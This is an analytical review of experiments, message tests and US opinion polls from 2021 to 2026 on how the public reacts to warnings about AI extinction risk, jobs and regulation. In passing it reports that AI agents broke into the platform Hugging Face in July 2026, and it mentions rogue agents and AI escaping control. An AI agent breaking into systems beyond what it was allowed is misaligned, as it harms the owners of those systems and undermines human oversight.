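Headlines give few reasons for their warnings, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave people the reasons one at a time and described the outcome as confusing. In its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans across four informal polls estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

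In an early version that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their risk estimates and 7 raised them. That version was small, but its result is a reason for caution about every experiment in this area, because people outside a survey usually hear the other side. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy about AI's contribution to music production. Readers rated it among the most compelling, though it raised their estimates less than most of the others did, so campaigners can learn little from ratings of how compelling a message is.

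An argument about the speed of change was among the three that raised estimates most, while an appeal to expert opinion ranked last. With about 45 people per argument, both rankings are uncertain. A commenter on the post offered a plausible reason for the low ranking of expert opinion. The appeal told readers that experts put the chance of extinction at about 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%, so people may have moved toward the experts' figure.

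Full articles had a larger effect in an experiment that a master's student at the University of Oxford ran with 1,200 Americans. The student randomly assigned each person to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article ended there, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

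The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated existential risk 7 out of 7, the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6, a far larger difference than chance would produce. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

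Support for regulation followed a different pattern. The student asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. The hopeful one raised it most, but the differences among the articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it is safer to conclude that a hopeful article did at least roughly as well as a frightening one. Readers who felt more fear supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article seems to have made up for causing less fear by persuading people that regulation would work and by being easier to believe.

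The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. Readers who felt more fear tended to support the pause more, and those who felt more hope tended to support it less, plausibly because people who think the problem is being handled well see less reason to stop. These correlations are weaker evidence than the differences between groups, because the student randomly assigned the articles but only measured the feelings. A person who was already anxious about technology might have reported more fear and also wanted a pause. The student also wrote the articles, and warned that the analysis tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

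Because every article said that AI was advancing fast, the experiment can't separate that claim from the warning. To do so, a researcher would need one article with both, one with the warning alone, one with the progress claim alone, and one with neither. Then

effect of the progress claim = average answer after both − average answer after the warning alone

A large difference would mean that the claim of rapid progress makes a warning more alarming, while a difference near zero would suggest that the danger alone caused the alarm. Comparing the progress-only article with the one that had neither would show whether the claim alarms readers without a warning. The Oxford results don't support one answer over another.

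Real articles by journalists and campaigners also raised concern. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven news items, with 50 people per item. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose least for a Fox News video (0.7 points) and most for items from *The Economist* and CNN (1.5 points). Average estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item.

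The group suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. More than 80% of readers expressed some trust in *The Economist* and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But articles in *Time* produced both the largest rise in estimated extinction risk and one of the smallest. The rise was 11 points for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who wants AI development shut down, and about 4 points for one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. Because the outlet was the same, the gap must come from the text, its author or chance, and chance is quite possible with 50 readers per article.

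The Observatory asked the same people the same questions before and after, with no control group, so some of the rise could come from participants guessing what the survey was for. A higher estimate also doesn't mean that a campaign has found its best message, because extinction messages ranked last in the tests described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

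### An hour in a lecture hall

The longest exposure was at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience had about 13 minutes more. Kestin raised objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values. Kestin and Soares wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* together, so one of them was the speaker whose effect the paper measured.

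About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the survey before the event, 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both. Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose among seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order from lowest to highest, so a few people crossing the 60% line could be enough to move it by a whole range.

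Six points is within the range that the Existential Risk Observatory measured after a single article or video. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard audience started with much higher estimates and answered in ranges, but it gives no sign that an hour-long talk by a book's author raises estimates several times as much as a magazine article.

Among the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Chance is a poor explanation for this split, which is about 3,700 times more likely if the true rate of moving up is 29 in 35 than if each person was equally likely to move up or down. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

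| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts' lack of upward movement can't be explained by their already being near the top of the scale. They had probably heard the arguments before. Their fall means little because it came from two people, who would both go down a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. The lack of any upward move is also weak evidence that experts differ from people who had heard a great deal. If experts had the same 22% chance of moving up, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

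Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found similar resistance. He surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings, including an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner presents a dramatic near-future scenario of rapid progress. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly but not significantly after the readings, and the warnings drew much the same response as the *WIRED* article. Some readers objected to the forecasting itself, including one who wrote, "They extrapolate naively from a graph."

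Only 87 people finished the part after the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparisons between groups that small reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly one step on Field's five-point scale, though having each person's earlier answers would have helped somewhat. The study could easily have missed a modest effect on experts. Many of these experts also knew little about the argument. For example, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as protecting themselves. Based on the Harvard pattern, such people should have been easier to persuade, so perhaps a live speaker who answers objections persuades them more than a short excerpt does.

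The Harvard result has three larger problems. The first is that the audience was already unusually concerned about AI. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of US voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may also be unusually open to its argument. The talk might have a smaller effect on people who would never attend, or a larger one, since most of them would be new to the subject.

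The study also had no control group to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker and the setting, and one would have been hard to arrange for a public lecture. Campaigners who give lawmakers the same warning in private meetings face the same difficulty. Forty people answered before the event but could not be matched to a later answer. If some of them left unpersuaded, the results from the other 89 would overstate the effect.

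The last problem is the pressure to agree, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. The larger shifts among newcomers suggest that the arguments changed their minds only if newcomers were no more willing than others to give the answer that seemed expected. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only at the end, so people impressed by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand. Organisers could easily test part of this by having a random half of the audience answer only before the talk and the other half only after, so that nobody answers the same question twice.

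Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority had little room to grow and rose only from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Average confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although Kestin repeatedly raised objections during the evening. Confidence rose most among people who had known little beforehand.

### Whether the effects last

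None of these researchers surveyed their participants again. The Harvard attendees answered at the event itself. Hoes and Gilardi excluded earlier participants from their later experiments. This kept earlier participation from affecting the results, but it also meant the June experiment could not test whether the headlines still affected people from February. Bingaman and colleagues, the Existential Risk Observatory and Field all list the lack of follow-up as a limitation of their own work.

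A follow-up would have to contact both the readers and the control group again, perhaps a month later. What lasts is then

share that persists = difference between the groups after a month ÷ difference on the day

The Observatory, summarising earlier research on persuasion, has suggested that about half of an effect tends to persist. If that holds for extinction warnings, the extinction headlines that moved opinion by 0.25 points in June 2024 would leave a difference of about 0.12 points. Detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many people. Hoes and Gilardi had about 1,200 people in each group in June, so an equally reliable follow-up would need about 4,800 in each, as many as their whole June sample. It would have to start with more than that to allow for dropouts.

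Asking new samples the same question gives a little indirect evidence that awareness of AI risk can grow outside a survey. The Observatory asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. The share who mentioned AI before seeing any news item rose from about 7% in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, to only about 12% in April 2023, after a month of prominent extinction warnings in mainstream news. The December sample included Dutch participants and the April sample was entirely American, so some of the rise may reflect a difference between countries.

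## Message tests that rank jobs, children and extinction

The experiments on extinction warnings compared people who had seen a warning with people who had not, but a campaign that can afford only one advertisement has to choose between subjects. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works to raise public concern about AI, tested messages about six subjects on Americans. Those about jobs and children scored highest, and those about extinction scored lowest.

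### The Seismic Foundation's test

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length, but some stated a risk directly, while others appealed to what most people think or told a very short story.

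In the MaxDiff test, each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The analysts weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seems to have mattered less for them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

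One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored low enough to pull down the average for its theme. The other two mental health messages averaged zero, the midpoint of the scale. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can change a theme's rank.

Trippenbach and colleagues overstate slightly when they call existential risk messages ineffective across all demographics. The theme ranked last or second-to-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A sample of this size would include only about 130 people that age, so their ranking is rough. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, while messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

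### How a MaxDiff score works

Each message appeared about 3,540 times:

1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages ÷ 18 messages ≈ 3,540

A simple score is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, a message about jobs appears 3,540 times, and people pick it as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times. Its score is (1,200 − 500) / 3,540 ≈ +0.20. Scores range from −1, if everyone picks the message as worst whenever it appears, to +1, if everyone picks it as best. Analysts often fit a statistical model instead, but the order usually comes out much the same.

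Sampling error is small in a test of this size. The margin of error on a score near zero is between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how consistent each person's answers are, so a gap of more than about 0.06 between two messages is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording of the messages is a larger source of uncertainty, because other writers would have produced different sentences about extinction, and some might have scored better.

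The scores also compare the messages only with each other. Every question produces one best and one worst pick, so the 18 scores average zero however good or bad the messages are. The ranking covers only the subjects included in the test.

Two very different messages can have the same score. In an invented example, a message put first 1,100 times and last 1,100 times would score zero, as would one put first 400 times and last 400 times. The first divides people, while the second draws few strong reactions. A campaign trying to recruit a few thousand committed volunteers might prefer the divisive message but couldn't identify it from the score alone.

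Most importantly for judgments of risk, a MaxDiff has no control group and does not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. All 18 messages may have raised concern, including the one in last place, as extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. People can also find a message compelling even if it changes their views less than rival messages do, as happened with the dummy argument about music production in the AI Impacts polls.

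Respondents in a message test also have to read whatever the researcher shows them. Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, an essay criticising how Democrats use polling, argues that such tests ignore how messages spread. The objection applies to Trippenbach and colleagues' test. Extinction ranked last among their themes, but by their own account the 2023 extinction statement has been the most successful effort to get public and media attention for AI's gravest risks.

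### Why extinction might rank last

Trippenbach and colleagues draw their explanations from psychological theories. They acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential", meaning that no experiment has shown that the same mechanisms operate when the subject is AI.

Their first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defend the views they already hold and dismiss the message. Trippenbach and colleagues give the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an example of a message people are likely to dismiss. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people at the Harvard talk about that book who raised their risk estimates also tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29), which doesn't look like defensive dismissal.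 But someone who avoids thoughts of death would probably not have attended, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

Seismic's own results are a better test of the theory. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten mass death, but that theme scored higher than existential risk. When the subject was children, focus group members repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides their families blamed on chatbots. The weapons result is harder to reconcile with the theory than this example, because the death of someone else's child doesn't remind people of their own death in quite the same way.

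Another, simpler explanation is that many people doubt AI will cause extinction, so they don't find messages about it compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by looking only at respondents who already think extinction is fairly likely. If those people still ranked the extinction messages last, avoidance would be the better explanation.

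The second explanation is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues support it with Google search data. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of particular deaths, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero during the coverage of Raine's death in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low, apart from a modest peak around the 2023 statement.

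These data are weak evidence. Google Trends scales each chart to its highest point, so a large surge in one phrase makes the others look flat. People worried about an AI takeover may also search for phrases other than "AI extinction". Searches made during a news story show that it got attention, but not that anyone's judgment changed. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the data are only illustrative.

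Experimental evidence gives more support to vividness, but it doesn't rule out warnings of catastrophe. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment in which stories with an identifiable victim raised concern because they were vivid. The most effective story was a hypothetical one about a future nerve agent designed with AI. Real events may help more when listeners are sceptical, since focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risk seemed plausible.

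Vividness explains Seismic's ranking less well. For jobs and children, messages that stated the risk directly did better than messages that told a story. The most story-like message on mental health, the therapist one, failed. One sentence may be too short to make a story vivid, and if so, this was not a fair test of storytelling.

The third explanation is that people attend to what affects them personally. Psychologists have found a related self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they connect it to themselves. If this explains the ranking, the people most exposed to a harm should care most about it, and some of Seismic's evidence fits. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland and sorted them into 20 segments by their attitudes. People in one segment, Tech-Positive Urbanites, were twice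 as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and their own jobs and finances were among their deepest concerns about AI.

Other findings conflict with this. People in another segment, the World Guardians, felt their own jobs were less vulnerable, yet they were almost twice as likely to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations. They were also the most likely to think there was too little regulation (60%). In the message test, the jobs and children themes did best among people aged 65 and over with adult children, though many people in that group must be retired. People without children ranked the children's theme second.

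Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, found a similar pattern in an October 2025 survey of 403 people. On a 0-to-5 scale, 43% rated their concern about AI's effects on society higher than their concern about its effects on their own lives, and only 2.4% did the reverse. The average gap was about half a point. The self-reference explanation could still hold if "what touches them" includes children, grandchildren and neighbours, but then it predicts much less. Concern is also different from attention, so someone who worries mostly about society may still read only the message about their own job.

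Another explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues is that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research, feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. The MaxDiff test can't confirm this, because it varied each message's subject and tactic but not the speed of change it described. The AI Impacts polls give a slight reason to doubt it, because an argument about the speed of change did comparatively well in them.

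All four researchers work in advocacy or close to it. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra at Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want a public movement for AI regulation and take extinction risk seriously, so their own fears don't explain why extinction ranked low. However, the foundation's June survey had already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects, and the October test was meant to validate that. Writers who expect extinction messages to fail may unintentionally write weaker ones. A fairer test would have people who favour each theme write its messages.

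They hope that pressure over chatbots and jobs will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. Their strategy also depends on this step, which the test could not examine. They warn that the pressure could instead produce only narrower measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

### Jobs rank lower when researchers measure willingness to act

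Calling a message compelling takes little effort, so it may not reliably show who will sign a petition or march. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested this more directly in a randomised controlled trial, which it describes in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The 3,467 participants read arguments about 11 harms from AI, including environmental damage, job losses, surveillance and extinction.

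*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the LessWrong forum by a technology founder, gives some results from a preregistered trial with British adults. On an index of how well each argument mobilised people, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index is presumably scaled so that the best-performing argument scores 100, so extinction's 14 means it came far behind environmental harms, not that 14% of readers acted.

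Extinction thus came last in both studies even though their methods, countries and messages differed, and that agreement is better evidence than either ranking alone. Jobs did much worse in the British trial than in Seismic's study, partly because Seismic didn't include an environmental theme for jobs to compete with. Another possible reason is that people in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone could therefore find a message about jobs the most compelling of four and still not write to a representative.

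The trial also measured behaviour. The funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned to record real actions such as signing a petition as well as intentions. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That total doesn't show which argument persuaded them, or how many would have signed without reading any. With 11 equal groups of about 315 people, and about a quarter of each group signing, the smallest detectable difference between two groups would be

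2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 315) ≈ 0.097

or about 10 percentage points. Petition signatures could therefore separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, but probably not two arguments next to each other.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, whereas in the Oxford experiment fear was associated with support for regulation. So the emotion linked to holding an opinion may differ from the one linked to acting on it. But anger may have predicted action only because people who were already politically active were angrier about AI.

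The LessWrong post also compares participation in real campaigns. About 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. This is weak evidence about which issue motivates people more, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest.

### Blue Rose Research and the five-year forecast

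Political advertisers also prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction, but they were trying to win votes. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, presented its findings in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* in March 2026. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. An issue near the bottom has more room to rise than inflation or health care, and the ranking doesn't show why AI rose.

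In the firm's polls, people worried more about what AI will do to workers in general than to their own households. In March, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. When asked about losing a job in that time for any reason, 52% were concerned. Losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job, so the higher figure for AI suggests that people were reacting to the question's wording rather than weighing probabilities.

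Blue Rose Research tells Democrats that too many conversations about AI concern "policy specifics, timelines, regulation", which miss the point for voters. It argues that voters want to know who is looking out for them in an economy they consider rigged. Yet its sample advertisement opens with a timeline: "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." That sentence makes a claim about both how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do, and the advertisement names no source for it.

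The advice and the advertisement can be reconciled, because voters may respond to a deadline that threatens their income even if they have no interest in a debate over when AGI will arrive. But the firm presents no version of the advertisement without the date, so the date's effect is unknown. Menon and Zhang found that changing the year in a text about job losses made little difference, though none of their texts put the losses at 75%. The rest of the advertisement could easily account for its appeal, since it promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, income protection up to $250,000, guaranteed health care and protected housing, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

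Another reason not to treat this as evidence about risk is that the outcome measured was support for Democrats. Blue Rose Research combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and estimated how much each one increased that support. Videos that made a populist case about AI increased it more than videos on other topics. The health care promise might move viewers towards the Democrats without making them more worried about AI, and viewers might also become very worried without changing their vote.

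The underlying policies also appealed to many Republicans. When asked what the government should prioritise, 50% of Trump voters chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and 24% chose incentives for innovation. However, the wording favoured the first answer, because the second mentioned letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

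## Opinion polls from 2021 to 2026

Message tests record what people find compelling on one occasion, while polls that repeat a question can show whether Americans grew more worried as AI systems improved. If better AI were enough to raise concern, the figures should have climbed fairly steadily since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The polls support a jump in concern in 2023, but there is much weaker evidence that concern then stayed flat while the systems improved quickly. The publicly visible events of 2026 seem to have raised AI's importance to the public more than they raised concern about it.

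### The repeated questions

Repeated polls can track opinion reliably only if the question stays the same, because new wording can look like a change of opinion. The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest wave surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In November 2021, the first wave's question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The change of wording probably mattered little, because the share who were more concerned was almost the same in 2021 and 2022.

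Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey series, run with Bentley University, on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The latest wave covered 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May 2026. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026. Fox News polls registered voters, and its question on worry appears in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, provides the most frequent readings from 2026 in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

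| Answer tracked | Readings |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Jul–Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (Jun 2025), 52% (Jun 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good ("equal amounts" offered) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sep 2026) |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (registered voters) | 56% (2023), 63% (Dec 2025) |
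| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (Dec 2025), 66% (Oct 2026) |
| AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress | 7% (Dec 2025), 11% (Aug 2026), 16% (Sep 2026), 21% (Oct 2026) |

Two more surveys cover the period around ChatGPT's release. The AIMS survey, run by the Sentience Institute, put the same 86 questions to 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 and to a new sample of 1,169 between April and June 2023. In April 2023, June 2023, and July to September 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. In the last round, 4,890 adults answered.

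### The jump in 2023

The largest change in Pew's series is the 14-point rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023. Both waves used the same wording, so a change in the question can't explain it. Concern rose by similar amounts in every age group, from 13 points among adults under 30 to 16 points among those over 50.

Pew's December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when most Americans had not tried it, and found no rise in concern over the previous year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and in May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. These three events fell between the two Pew surveys, so the timing fits a reaction to the systems and a reaction to warnings about them equally well.

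*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT by 2023. For these people to account for the whole 14-point rise, nearly four in five of them (14 / 18) would have had to move into the "more concerned" group within months, which is implausible. Most of the people who changed their answer had probably not used the product, so what they heard about AI must have mattered more than their own experience. They heard capability claims, extinction warnings, jokes, and news about homework, and Pew's question cannot separate their effects.

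AIMS also found that perceived threat from AI rose significantly between its 2021 and 2023 waves, as did support for banning technologies related to sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. People also expected sentient AI sooner, making this one of the few surveys in which earlier expected dates accompanied higher perceived threat. But the waves were 16 months or more apart, and in 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, drew wide coverage by claiming that one of the company's systems was sentient. Given the survey's subject, that story could have affected the answers as much as ChatGPT did.

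### Concern from 2023 to 2025

Pew's figure hardly moved for nearly three years after August 2023. The four readings from 2023 to 2026 are all within 2 points of one another, and chance alone often produces differences of up to 2.5 points between two waves of about 3,500 people. Meanwhile, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and the systems they used became far better at mathematics, programming and other tasks. In this series, improvement did not bring more concern.

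Other series do not show a flat period. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% between 2023 and 2025. The share of voters who were very worried about AI in Fox News polls rose by seven points in the two years to December 2025. In Rethink Priorities' survey, worry was higher in the summer of 2024 than in April or June 2023. The organisation estimated that a randomly chosen American in 2024 would be more worried than one from June 2023 about 56% of the time, and more than one from April 2023 about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. If answers follow a bell curve, these are modest rises of roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. In the 2024 survey, 60% still worried not at all or only a little.

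Differences between the questions probably explain part of this disagreement. Pew asks which of two feelings is stronger, so people who were already more concerned than excited cannot report that their concern has grown. Progress may also raise both feelings at once. Someone who finds a chatbot more useful and more unsettling than last year's might give Pew the same answer both times, but would report more worry to Rethink Priorities, whose scale had five levels from "not at all" to "nearly all the time". The steady Pew results are therefore weak evidence that nobody became more worried.

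Age groups also moved in opposite directions, which the national average doesn't show. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 47% among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 52% among those aged 50 to 64 and from 61% to 56% among those over 65. By June 2026, the share had reached 55% among adults under 30, the first majority in that group. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

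Young adults use chatbots the most and worry more about AI, but individuals who use AI more often tend to worry less. In Navigator's October poll, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who used AI rarely or never. This gap does not show that using AI calms people, because people who dislike AI avoid it. Young adults may also worry more for reasons unrelated to the tools, such as the prospect of looking for a first job.

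### The events of 2026

Concern rose again, but much of the rise came too early for the year's best-known events to have caused it. The share answering "more harm than good" in Quinnipiac's polls rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before Claude Mythos arrived in April and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Gallup's figure had risen from 31% to 39% by early May, also before the break-in.

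The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points, from 44% to 55%, partly because fewer people gave no opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% (44 / 82) to 62% (55 / 89).

The polls agree most closely about jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, a larger change than in the share answering "more harm than good". Pew's share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and Gallup's share expecting fewer over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in the latest year. Because three pollsters found increases using different wordings,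 chance or the wording of one question is unlikely to explain the trend. But only 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Arntz and colleagues had found the same gap between worry about employment in general and worry about one's own job.

The polls don't establish whether the July break-in and the warnings that followed raised concern further. Pew's latest wave ended in June, before the break-in. Quinnipiac's figure was two points lower in September than in March. If the September sample was about as large as March's, the margin of error on that change is about 4.7 points, so concern could have risen by 2 or 3 points, but a large rise is unlikely. Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, so it could also have missed alarm about rogue agents. The share of angry respondents in Rutgers' surveys rose,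 but those surveys were taken in late 2024 and August 2026, so the increase may have come before the break-in.

The salience of AI rose after July. Navigator asks people to choose from a list the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose by 4 points in the eight months to August, then by 5 points in each of the next two months. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common size, the margin of error on each of those monthly changes would be 3 to 3.5 points. AI gained more over the year than any other issue Navigator tested, and it also gained the most in Blue Rose Research's ranking.

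Support for more regulation rose less, by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, but it started at 60% and had less room to grow. The increase is probably real, since a change of about four points would be significant with samples of 1,000. Support was measured only twice, however, so it could have risen before the break-in, after it, or gradually. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) now want more regulation, as do 57% of people who say they love AI.

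Opposition to data centres grew at about the same time. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split, with 44% in support. According to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, an Annenberg poll found 49% opposed early in 2026 and 61% in the summer. Many opponents gave local reasons. Of the people who told Quinnipiac in March that they would oppose a data centre in their community, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so it did not measure how many also had the dangers of AI in mind.

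The interpretation at the start of this section therefore needs two corrections. Concern rose on at least one measure after 2023, and that rise began well before the summer 2026 incidents that might seem to explain it. Those incidents may instead have made people who were already worried think that politicians should act on AI.

### Levels in the autumn of 2026

The September and October polls asked many questions for the first time, so they show levels of opinion but not trends. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too quickly (76% to 54%).

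That figure is almost identical to the 63% who told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, but comparing the two doesn't show whether opinion changed over the summer, because the questions were worded differently. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and NORC asked about AI technology in the United States.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, 47% preferred to slow development, while another 30% would halt work on powerful systems. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards.

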